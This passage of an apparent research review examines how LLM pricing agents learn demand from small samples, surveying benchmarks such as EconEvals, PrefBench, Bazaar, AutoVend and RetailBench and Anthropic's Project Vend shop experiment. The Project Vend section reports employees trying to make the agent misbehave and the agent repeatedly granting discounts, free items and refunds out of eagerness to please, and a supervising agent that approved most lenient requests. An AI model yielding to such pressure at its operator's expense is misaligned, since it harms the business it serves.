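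The null result for lucky successes is also less reassuring for a new shop, because Nakayashiki's models could check a lucky success against hundreds of recorded runs. The soda agent in the opening example drew its conclusion from one good day, when it sold three cans at $3, and had no other data to check it against.

### Whether a model counts its evidence

An agent that noticed how little evidence it had would avoid many of these mistakes. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at noticing this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. Many people answered that there was no difference. The small hospital should record more, about 15% of days compared with 7% at the large one, because the share of boys varies more in small samples.

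*CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, cites 2023 research in which models struggled to reason about sample size. By 2024, the larger models could mostly answer textbook questions about it. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked four large models three classic questions about sample size, 100 times each. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time. GPT-4 was right every time on two questions but made the typical human error every time on the third. Llama 3 70B made the typical human error every time on a different question.

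These results show that a model can know the principle, but not that it applies the principle when nobody asks about it. The wording of such famous questions is also likely to be in the training data. In another of their tests, models saw a chart of past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, expected recent highs and lows to last longer than they did, as people do. The larger models' expectations were close to correct.

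A test from November 2026 comes closer to what a pricing agent does. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight a model gives its current belief when new evidence arrives. The researchers described a coin's past tosses to the model, either as the full sequence of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved. An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses gives them the weight of 64 in either format.

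The nine open-weight models in the test didn't do this. They gave a sequence of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model, and a summary of the same tosses the weight of 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no more accurate than the smallest, with 8 billion. The three smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64, which is a direct form of sample-size neglect.

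In a shop, visitors' buying decisions would replace the tosses. Suppose 32 of the soda shop's first 64 visitors bought at $3, and 12 of the next 16 did. The table shows the buying rate that three agents would estimate if they started with no prior estimate of demand and differed only in how much weight they gave the first 64 visitors.

| Weight given to the first 64 visitors | Estimated buying rate at $3 | Expected revenue per visitor |
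|---|---|---|
| 64 (correct) | 55% | $1.65 |
| 9 | 65% | $1.94 |
| 151 | 52% | $1.57 |

If the shop knew that another price brought in $1.80 a visitor, the agent that treats 64 visitors as nine would wrongly switch to $3 after one or two good days. The agent that treats them as 151 would make the right choice here but would be slow to notice a real change in demand. If pricing agents share this habit, an agent could give the same sales more or less weight in its notes than in its log, and the shop's owner would have no easy way to tell which.

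Reasoning fixed much of the problem. When the models wrote out the counts first, they gave 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67, whichever form the evidence took. But they then relied on the count they had written, even when it was wrong.

Some models also draw conclusions that no sample size could support. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of exactly equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. One prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would choose the same way, because the Tenit option was always the larger amount. The choices show only that people don't value a Tana much more than a Tenit. The models nevertheless inferred that people liked Tenits better and favored Tenits in their own choices.

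A sale at $3 also shows only that the customer was willing to pay at least $3, so an agent that concludes "customers like this price" mistakes a lower limit for a preference. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen 2.5 is a current model, and an agent with a demand model in its prompt might do better. But if the error carried over to pricing, more sales at the same price would only reinforce it.

### Overreacting to new data while exploring too little

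Most evidence on how models update their beliefs suggests that they overreact to new results, although an agent that settles early on one option may appear to ignore them. Nakayashiki cites Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), who found that models in repeated-choice games react strongly to the most recent outcomes. Li and colleagues found that models treat 64 recorded tosses as worth at most 53, and a model that undervalues its old evidence gives new evidence too much influence.

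The most detailed study of this puzzle comes from laboratory science. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments using seven sets of real laboratory results, for example on proteins and chemical reactions. In each of ten steps, a model proposed a small batch of candidates and saw how well they had worked before proposing the next. The tasks had between 301 and more than 159,000 candidates, but no task allowed more than 100 tests.

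Akke and colleagues measured overreaction by testing whether agents' estimates tended to reverse. If a rational seller expects tomorrow's sales to raise its estimate of demand, it should raise the estimate today, so it can't predict the direction of its next revision. When an agent overreacts, its high estimates tend to come back down and its low ones tend to go back up. To track these changes, Akke and colleagues had another model read each agent's written reasoning and record the agent's beliefs about every option. They also corrected for errors in these readings, which can make even a rational agent seem to overreact.

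All five models overreacted on every task where the researchers could measure beliefs. They did so whether the prompt gave the full chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or disguised the task as a puzzle about cars, animals and trees. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results, when the models had the least data, as after later batches.

The models with reasoning switched on nevertheless kept proposing candidates close to those already in the prompt, and covered less of the search space than a method that makes one random change to the best candidate so far. Exploring came up in 92% of their written reasoning, but the strength of the intention to explore was unrelated to how new their choices were. Telling them to explore made no difference. Akke and colleagues call this tendency to stay close to the prompt's candidates context-stickiness.

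Overreaction and early commitment can both hold because one concerns what an agent believes and the other concerns which evidence it collects. Suppose the soda shop's agent shows $2.25 to one visitor, who refuses, and $3.00 to another, who buys. Under the steep demand curve $2.25 is the better price, and this unlucky start happens one time in six. A greedy agent that begins with no opinion will now charge $3.00, whether or not it overreacts. The difference appears when it has to change its mind:

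- **An agent that weighs each visitor correctly** estimates that one third of visitors would buy at $2.25, which would bring in 75 cents a visitor. If the next six visitors all refuse at $3.00, its estimate for that price falls below 75 cents and it returns to $2.25. This happens about 9% of the time.
- **An agent that treats each visitor as five** estimates that only one in seven would buy at $2.25, for 32 cents a visitor. It takes ten refusals in a row at $3.00 to bring it back, which happens less than 2% of the time.

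The second agent revised its beliefs more sharply at the start, which makes it less likely to correct itself. This is incomplete learning, as in Rothschild's shop, but overreaction makes it harder to escape. That LLM pricing agents get stuck this way is an inference from experiments in other fields.

Asking models to explore helped in the experiments by Sasso and colleagues and by Austin and colleagues, but not in those by Akke and colleagues, probably because of the number of options. In a game with three or five named options, a model can explore by picking a name it hasn't tried. With thousands of candidates, it has to work out which untried ones would be most informative, and that requires an estimate of uncertainty that the models couldn't produce unaided. An agent choosing from five listed prices resembles the first case, while an agent that can charge any amount falls between the two,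 because its many options differ only in a single number.

Akke and colleagues also removed the list of past results from the prompt and left the model with a statistical tool trained on the same results. The model's choices then became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling. The effect on the quality of its candidates varied too much across seven tasks to measure. Where good candidates lay close together, staying near the known ones may even have helped. Good prices often lie close together because revenue usually changes smoothly with price. The seller in Besbes and Zeevi's method also stays close to its last price and still reaches the best one, but only because it tests neighboring prices on large batches of customers.

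## LLM agents setting prices in controlled experiments

To test whether a model can learn demand, researchers write a demand formula, leave it out of the prompt, and return sales and profit for each price the model charges. Because they know the best price from the formula, they can measure how far the model's price is from it.

### One product and steady demand

Keppo and colleagues tested a pricing agent without rivals before their experiments on competition. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sold one product for 300 rounds. Its prompt gave the unit cost of $1, a log of up to 100 recent rounds and the model's latest strategy, and asked for the highest long-run profit. The model was not told the share of customers who would buy at price p, which was 1/(1 + e^(4(p − 2))), so half would buy at $2.

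The model began with prices between $1.33 and $1.50, which earn 56% to 80% of the best possible profit. It then tried much higher prices, up to $5.00, where almost nobody buys. By round 224 it had settled at $1.82, within 1% of the best price of about $1.80. The difference reduced its profit by less than 0.1%. It explained an early test as "Testing the upper bound of willingness-to-pay", and later wrote that marginal revenue and marginal cost implied a price of $1.80.

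The model can therefore experiment on purpose, which a myopic seller doesn't do. It can also do the pricing arithmetic. In a one-round version with two products, Keppo and colleagues put the demand formula in the prompt, and the model priced within 5% of the optimum in 48 of 50 runs. For the hidden-demand test, however, they show only one price path and don't state how many runs they made.

The test gives little evidence about small samples, because sales followed the formula and the researchers describe no random variation. Each round gave the model the exact share of customers who would buy at that price. A shop would need about 8,200 visitors to measure a buying rate of 69%, the rate at the best price, to within one percentage point. At nine visitors a day, the soda shop would take two and a half years to get that many.

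With data this good, a simple program needs very few rounds. Besbes and Zeevi's method of fitting a line to two neighboring prices, starting at $1.50, would move to about $2.30 and then reach $1.81 in the fifth round, without knowing the shape of the demand curve. The language model's 224 rounds show that it can eventually find a good price, but they don't show that it uses data efficiently. The market also had no unusually good days that could have misled the model.

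*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of economic tasks for LLM agents, ran a similar test on three other models, with each model setting prices for 300 rounds as the only seller in a market with steady demand. A model passed a run if nearly all its prices in the last 100 rounds were within 5% of the best price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o passed all three of their runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two. Three passes out of three are weak evidence, since the exact 95% interval for the pass rate starts at 29%. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 failed a similar test, while the next version, DeepSeek-V3.1, did well enough to use. A firm therefore can't assume that a model passes because a closely related model does.

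### Demand that changes during the test

The main pricing task in *EconEvals* is harder. The model sells one, four or ten products for 100 rounds, and the program clears the conversation after each round. The model keeps only its own notes and access to the sales data. It doesn't see the demand formula, and the best prices either move steadily in one direction or rise and fall in cycles. When they move steadily, they can rise by as much as a fifth, or fall by as much as a third, over the last 50 rounds.

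The score is the profit from those 50 rounds as a share of the best possible profit, averaged over 12 markets at each level of difficulty.

| Products | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 76% |
| 4 | 69% | 53% | 70% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% | 47% |

Even with one product, the models lost 17% to 31% of the available profit. Claude's lead was statistically significant only with ten products. The change in demand probably explains much of the gap between these scores and those in the steady market, but the models also had a third as many rounds in the changing market and were scored by a different measure.

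The drift here followed a regular pattern, so old sales data stayed useful to an agent that worked it out, whereas a seller facing random drift has to discard old data. For example, an agent that noticed its best price rising by 0.5% of its starting level each round could correct every earlier observation for the change. The models had functions for reading data, writing notes and setting prices, but no calculation tool. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones might do much better.

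### Offers that almost everybody accepts

A seller can also misjudge demand by never charging enough for a buyer to refuse. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) simulated 7,500 buyers of optional extras for a Mercedes sedan. The model received a list of the extras, their total list price, their cost (half the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, including age and income bands, but not the most the buyer would pay. It had up to five rounds to agree on a price. A buyer accepted any offer at or below their maximum, and otherwise refused, made a counteroffer or left.

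Lei compared three models with a random seller and with a fixed rule that started at 2.2 times the list price and dropped in steps to 1.1 times. The last column of the table is a rough estimate. It assumes that the bundles sold were typical of those offered and that each extra was equally likely to appear, which gives an average list price of about $13,700.

| Seller | Buyers who bought | Profit per buyer | Average sale price relative to list |
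|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 73% | $14,774 | 2.0 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 | 1.0 times |
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | 0.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | 0.8 times |

The models almost always closed the deal with their first offer. Kimi K2.6 did so with every buyer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash with 7,408 of them. Because the negotiation ended there, the model got no information about how much more it could have charged.

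Lei concludes that the models put agreement ahead of profit. The estimated prices suggest another explanation, that the models started from the list price. That would be sensible with real buyers, since few would pay twice the list price for options they could get at list price from another dealer. But the simulated buyers had no other dealer, and many would pay about double. A model that relied on its knowledge of car sales would therefore do badly here even if it reasoned well about its evidence.

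Each negotiation also started afresh, so the models could not learn from one buyer to the next. Kimi K2.6 had no record that thousands of earlier buyers had all said yes, which would have suggested that its prices were too low. *PrefBench* therefore measures a model's first guess and how readily it tests that guess on one customer, rather than what it infers from a sales history.

A prompt that explained the scenario, the scoring and the buyers' behavior in more detail made DeepSeek V4 Flash more cautious. Its profit per buyer fell to $4,143, and it sold to 99.9% of buyers. Lei ran these tests with the models' reasoning mode off. In a trial of 100 buyers with reasoning on, the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro earned $5,232 per buyer and also settled in the first round.

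### What a won customer doesn't reveal

In the *Bazaar* benchmark, the same customers return, so a model can learn from them. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, had each model sell to 24 simulated customers for about 80 rounds. For each customer in each round, the model set a price and chose a level from 0 to 4 on three features, named only A, B and C so that general knowledge about products couldn't help. Three rule-based rivals also made offers, and the customer took whichever of the four offers was worth the most to them after subtracting the price. The model then saw the winning product and price and updated its notes on that customer.

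Winning an auction, like making a sale, doesn't show how much more the model could have charged. Ahmed and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's profit with that of an imaginary seller who knew every customer's tastes and the rivals' offers. They split the difference into profit missed in auctions the model lost but could have won profitably, and profit missed in auctions it won at too low a price. The last column divides the second amount by a rough count of auctions won.

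| Model | Auctions won | Profit | Missed by losing | Missed while winning | Missed per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, most reasoning | 68% | $2,976 | $2,678 | $3,628 | about $2.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | $2,614 | $1,565 | $4,264 | about $2.90 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 76% | $1,936 | $1,570 | $5,058 | about $3.60 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 36% | $266 | $7,703 | $3,054 | about $4.50 |

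The best model earned 32% of what the fully informed seller would have earned. On an average win, it made $2.39 and could have made about $2.90 more with a higher price or a better choice of features.

Ahmed and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as turning from a "Loser" into an "Underpricer" when it reasons more, because the profit it missed on auctions it won rose by about $2,000. But it also won twice as many auctions and missed less profit per win. More reasoning therefore seems to have improved its prices somewhat and its choice of products a great deal.

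Thompson sampling, whose only feedback was whether it had won or lost, earned $1,426. It beat six of the eleven models at their default settings but earned less than half as much as the best model. A firm that compares a language model only with other language models could miss that a simple statistical program would do better.

### Blaming costs for a change in taste

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed their tastes without warning. Each swapped the values they placed on two features, so a customer who had cared about A but not B now cared about B but not A.

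Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won one of these customers in 30 of 34 rounds by offering A at level 4, B at 0 and C at 3 for $85. In its notes, it described this as "Pure exploitation mode, no reason to deviate from this proven winning formula." In round 35 the customer's tastes for A and B swapped, and the model lost. It described the loss as an anomaly and cut the price by $1.

After five straight losses, the model wrote that its base cost of $70 was the problem and that its competitors seemed to have lower base costs, though every seller had the same base cost. The model went back to its old product at the lowest price that covered its costs and lost all 35 remaining rounds with that customer. A product with B at level 4, A at 0 and C unchanged would have been worth exactly as much to the customer as the old product had been, and would have cost the model the same to supply.

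Keeping the old offer after one loss was reasonable, since a rival could have cut its price. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for keeping its offer after its first loss to the same customer: "One data point doesn't warrant abandoning a 21-win streak." Three rounds later, it began to consider that the customer's tastes might have changed. By Sonnet's fifth straight loss, chance was no longer a good explanation. At its earlier rate of four losses in 34 rounds, five in a row would happen about once in 44,000 tries. Sonnet eventually accepted that something had changed, but it settled on a wrong cause and never tested it. Offering a different product for one round would have been a useful test.

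That example covers one customer in one run, but the averages show a similar problem. For customers whose tastes changed, Ahmed and colleagues compared the win rate just before the change with the rate in the last ten rounds. Sonnet 4.6 ended 13 percentage points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 ended 19 points lower, although those two had improved fastest in the first 30 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points higher. The best models recovered within 5 to 10 rounds, whereas Thompson sampling, a statistical method, took about 30.

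GPT-5.3 failed in a different way. With one customer, it kept switching between products that offered a single feature, and in five runs it never tried the best combination of all three. It explored only within a set of options it had already narrowed. A pricing agent could make the same mistake by testing only $2.90, $3.00 and $3.10 when the best price is $2.25.

### How prompts, sales logs and notes change the search

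Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the prices that LLM agents end up charging. In their study of algorithmic collusion, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents one of two prompts that both asked for the highest long-run profit. One warned against undermining profitability, while the other mentioned exploration and aggressive pricing and said that undercutting the competitor would increase sales volume. Garra repeated this experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs of 300 rounds with each prompt. The average price over the last 50 rounds was above the competitive level of about $1.47 in 76% of runs with the cautious prompt and 29% of runs with the other.

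The result doesn't show that asking for exploration improves learning, because the second prompt also hinted at undercutting and these figures measure final prices rather than how many prices the agents tried. The hint can't have taught the agents much about demand, since Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents with the cautious prompt already knew that lower prices sell more.

The time horizon in a prompt also matters. In theory, a seller that cares only about today has no reason to test prices. When Keppo and colleagues told two competing agents to ignore future profit, the DeepSeek agents still found the competitive price of $1.47, but the GPT-5-mini agents ended at about $1.05, barely above their cost of $1.00. By a rough calculation, either GPT-5-mini agent could have more than tripled its profit in that round by charging about $1.33. Telling a model how many attempts it has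 may not help it plan its tests. In a purchasing task from *EconEvals*, this information did not consistently make Gemini 1.5 Pro try more options.

The form of the sales log also affects what an agent reasons about. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. In one, the agent read a raw log that included its rival's prices and set a price every period. In the other, it read a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigned a probability to each price on a list, and a program drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. Agents that saw raw logs with rival prices discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their written explanations, compared with 3% to 6% for agents that saw summaries without rival prices. The agents with summaries wrote mostly about which prices had earned money and which hadn't, which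 is closer to estimating demand.

Summary-type agents learned faster than several standard algorithms. Over 2,000 periods, they earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four such algorithms, including UCB. These algorithms treat prices as separate options or adjust slowly, and markets with only such slow learners took 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle. The agents' advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

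To find out how the summary agents updated their prices, Bichler and colleagues built a simple program that imitates them. At each update, the program does the following:

1. Give each price a score that rises with its recent profit.
2. Lower the score of any price above the one the agent has charged most often recently, and lower it more the further above it is.
3. Favor the prices with high scores, with a small chance of trying slightly higher ones.
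4. Mix the result with the probabilities from the previous update, so that most of the old plan survives.

This program came closer to the agents' final prices than any alternative the researchers tried. The agents' average price moved by at least one step on the list in only 22% of updates.

Avoiding higher prices makes sense in a market where a seller that charges more than its rival sells nothing, but it would hurt a seller without rivals whose price is too low. If the flat demand curve is correct, the soda shop should move from $3 to $4.50, but an agent that searched this way would test only the next few prices up and favor its current one. Bichler and colleagues fitted their program only to markets with a rival, so a seller without one might search differently.

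An agent's notes can help it keep a good price, but they can also stop it from finding a better one. In the *Bazaar* auctions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a long list of prices for every customer, under a heading with an instruction to change nothing. It earned the most profit of any model, but at its default settings its win rate ended 12 points lower with customers whose tastes had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes were typically only 325 characters long by round 30, and in one run they included a product and price to try next with the only customer it was still losing. Gemini recovered better, but Ahmed and colleagues did not swap notes between models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the notes from other differences between the models.

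### A test with one to twenty customers

These experiments give a model dozens of rounds, exact demand figures or a single customer at a time, and score its profit. None of them measures what the model concludes about willingness to pay after a handful of sales. Profit can't show whether a model has drawn too strong a conclusion, because an overconfident agent may be lucky and a careful one may lose money on a useful price test.

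A direct test would show the model sales data from one to twenty customers and record its estimates before it sets a price. The prompt could describe the soda shop's two demand curves, a steep one on which one third of visitors buy at $3 and a flat one on which two thirds do, and say that the two are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the correct estimate for every sales record.

| Sales record at $3 | Exact 95% interval for the buying rate | Correct probability of the flat curve |
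|---|---|---|
| 3 cans in one day, visitors not counted | none | 50% |
| 1 buyer out of 1 visitor | 2.5%–100% | 67% |
| 3 buyers out of 3 visitors | 29%–100% | 89% |
| 3 buyers out of 4 visitors | 19%–99% | 80% |
| 10 buyers out of 20 visitors | 27%–73% | 50% |

The first row is the opening example, in which the sales fit both curves equally well, so they should not change the model's belief. An answer well above 50% would mean the model treats sales as evidence that customers will accept a higher price. In the other rows, an answer too far from 50% would mean the model gives each customer too much weight, and one too close to 50% would mean too little.

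A second version would leave out the two curves and ask the model to estimate what share of visitors would buy at $3.00 and at $3.50, with a range for each. Half of the prompts would describe the product as a can of soda and half as an unnamed item. Each prompt would also need a copy with no sales data, to record the model's prior estimates. Comparing answers for the soda and the unnamed item would show how much the model relies on general knowledge of prices, and comparing answers based on one customer and on twenty would show how much it relies on the sales data.

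The researchers would then ask for the next price and a note for the next session. A new session would receive either the note alone or the note with the sales record, and in both cases six customers would then refuse the new price. Comparing the two groups would show whether the note had made a guess harder to correct. With 100 sessions for each combination, the experiment could estimate how often the model went back to the old price, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

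## LLM agents running simulated and real shops

An agent that runs a whole shop sets prices while it also buys stock, answers customers and manages cash, and a mistake in any of these jobs can lead to a bad price. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the products, set the prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked with customers on Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave, and the shop lost money.

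### Pricing mistakes in Project Vend

Anthropic describes several pricing mistakes from this first phase. Few of them look like overgeneralizing from a handful of sales.

In one shop run by an LLM agent, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. A seller learns more from such an offer than from an ordinary sale, because it shows that one customer will pay at least $100 before the shop has bought any stock. The agent could have made roughly $85 before shipping without inferring anything about other customers. An agent that overgeneralized from the offer might have ordered a whole case, but this one did not act on it.

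The agent's most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and some were below cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. Selling below cost loses money whatever the demand, so the agent was missing a fact about its costs. It may also have read too much into the rush of orders, which showed only that customers would pay prices at which the shop lost money. We can't separate the two errors using Anthropic's account.

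The agent also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. If a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop must sell four times as many to make the same profit. One employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of the shop's customers, so almost every customer qualified for the discount. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

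A request for a discount is weak evidence about willingness to pay, because a customer who would pay $3 has as much reason to ask as one who wouldn't. Anthropic suspects a different cause for Claude's discounts, namely that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

The agent raised a price because of high demand only once, when it moved Sumo Citrus, a variety of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. This is the closest parallel to the soda shop that went from $3 to $3.50 after three sales. If we ignore the cost of the fruit, the shop made more money only if it kept more than 85% of its buyers. Anthropic gives no sales figures from before or after the change, so we can't tell whether the agent had good reason to make it.

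The agent also kept selling Coke Zero at $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. Customers who know about the free cans will pay little or nothing for a Coke Zero from the shop, regardless of past sales, so that single remark should have greatly lowered the agent's estimate of what they would pay.

These incidents suggest that the agent mostly responded too little to evidence about demand. But Anthropic chose which incidents to report and had reason to pick the most striking ones, so it might have left out small, poorly justified price changes.

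### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the project's second phase. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent as its manager and a third to design merchandise.

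Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was prompting the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. The agent's prices tended to rise as a result. This corrects the mistake with the metal cubes, but the check doesn't provide information about what customers will pay.

Suppose the soda shop pays $1 per can and always charges twice its cost. At $2, it would earn 82% of the maximum profit if the steep demand curve is correct, but only 44% if the flat one is. Anthropic's manager agent, Seymour Cash, set a similar rule when it ordered a profit margin of at least 50% on everything.

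The manager was less useful than the procedure. After it was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised and had many of the same weaknesses.

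Replacing discounts with refunds could also distort what the agent learns. The log records a discounted sale at the price the customer paid, but it can record a refunded sale at full price. An agent that fails to match the refund to the sale will overestimate customers' willingness to pay.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for deals. The tungsten cubes became profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them in-house.

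### Twenty simulated vending machines

Researchers can run the same simulated shop many times with a demand formula they know. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agent chose from 1,372 products, set a separate price for each product on each machine, ordered stock to a shared warehouse, and paid 35 yuan for each restocking visit to a machine. Five models each completed three runs.

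For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that orders stock by standard inventory formulas, stocks products according to their past sales, and adjusts prices through small trials that compare gross profit. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat this program, and none of the other 12 runs did.

To score the agent's prices, the researchers kept each machine's products and stock fixed and searched for the prices with the highest expected gross profit. They call the difference between that profit and the expected gross profit at the agent's prices pricing regret. The fourth column of the table shows this regret multiplied by 20 machines and 180 days, then divided by the seller's total gain, which gives a rough idea of how much the pricing errors mattered.

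| Seller | Gain in 180 days (yuan) | Pricing regret (yuan per machine per day) | Regret as a share of gain | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,000 | 30.18 | 40% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 171,000 | 4.32 | 9% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,000 | 2.45 | 8% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94,000 | 4.22 | 16% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,000 | 1.32 | 8% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 52,000 | 3.29 | 23% | 42% |

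Pricing did not hold most of the models back. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest pricing regret but gained little more than a third as much as the program, while the most profitable model had by far the highest pricing regret. All five models chose a worse mix of products than the program, and Claude's machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days.

Claude's score also makes its pricing look better than it was. The measure takes the stock as given and counts regret in yuan, so a machine with little stock has little profit to lose through bad prices. As a share of what each seller gained, regret is almost the same for Claude, GLM-5.3-Flash and the program.

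#### The assumed response to price

GPT-6.1 Sol's high regret depends on the simulator's price response, which Shi, Li and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They used six months of records from 99 real vending machines, which sold 220,128 items, to model how popular each product was and how much each machine sold. They set price elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the type of location, so that a 1% higher price makes a product 2.4% to 3.5% less attractive. They describe the price response as unvalidated by design. Their comparison of simulated and real sales couldn't test it because they kept every product at its reference price.

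The simulator adds up these responses so that a machine's sales rise more and more slowly as its products become more attractive in total. Making everything on a fully stocked machine less attractive therefore reduces sales only a little. With an elasticity of 3, doubling every price cuts the attraction of each product to one eighth, but by the simulator's formulas the machine still sells 83% as many items, whereas real customers would probably go to the nearest shop. If the goods cost half their reference price, gross profit rises to two and a half times its old level.

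An agent with full, well-chosen shelves therefore has the most to gain from much higher prices in this simulator, which probably explains a good part of GPT-6.1 Sol's regret. The rule-based program also had a good range of products, though emptier shelves, and it lost far less. It may have found the higher prices because it kept trying them.

#### Nine sales a month

AutoVend's agents have to learn from small samples of sales. The real machines it is based on averaged about 12 sales a day each. If a machine carries 40 products, each product sells about nine times a month on average. With an elasticity of 3, raising one product's price by 10% would cut its expected monthly sales from about nine to about seven. Chance alone moves a monthly count of nine up or down by about three, so an agent that judged the price change from one month on one machine would mostly be reacting to noise. It could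 get a better estimate by pooling sales data from machines of the same type.

The prompt warned the models that daily sales vary randomly around an underlying rate, and that estimating that rate takes a longer window of observations. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the models would have allowed for chance without the warning. Its score also doesn't measure how they weighed nine sales, because an agent can reason well about prices and still lose money on stock and visits.

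### Checking the evidence before changing a price

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what agents do before they change a price. Its agents ran a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days. Unlike AutoVend, RetailBench takes its price response from historical grocery sales, which is better than assuming one. But the grocery experiment by Bray and colleagues showed that ordinary price changes can be a misleading guide to customers' true response.

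The researchers required an agent to look up a product's current price, cost, stock, and recent sales and profit on the same day, before changing its price. They had a similar list for orders to suppliers. GPT-5.5 looked up everything on the list before 97% of its price changes and orders. Grok-4.3 never did, and MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 also often acted on partial evidence.

An agent makes a complete check by opening the sales history, even if the history contains two sales, and regardless of what it concludes from them. An agent that relied on yesterday's notes would fail even if it knew the figures. The measure can detect a model that changes prices without looking at the sales history, but not one that looks and then overgeneralizes.

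The researchers also measured how far each price was from a target, the price with the highest average profit in the recorded history. GPT-5.5 came closest of the models, with an average distance of 18%. A hand-written policy with access to hidden information was 2% away. This gap overstates the models' weakness, because the policy sets its prices by much the same rule that defines the target. The target is also unreliable for products with few sales. A price that the shop charged on two good days can have the best average by luck, and a cautious agent would be right to avoid it. Any agent that tested a new price would also score badly.

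The agents ran the store badly. Among the best runs for each of the seven models, GPT-5.5's had the highest final net worth, about 24,400 after starting with 30,000, while the hand-written policy reached about 131,500. The store stayed open for all 180 days in only two of these runs. Pricing was one of several problems. Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 22% of the time, which led to more returns and worse reviews. They also dealt with at most eight products a day, although the store often sold more than 30.

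### Agents that rarely touch their prices

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, shows the opposite of hasty repricing. It had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each. The models buy goods from simulated suppliers, list them in up to four stores, and sell to customers whose demand follows a hidden formula.

Only 0.66% of the models' actions set prices. A single such action can change many prices, but nine of the 18 models averaged fewer than three such actions a year. Their prices stayed the same while seasons, promotions and store reputation changed demand.

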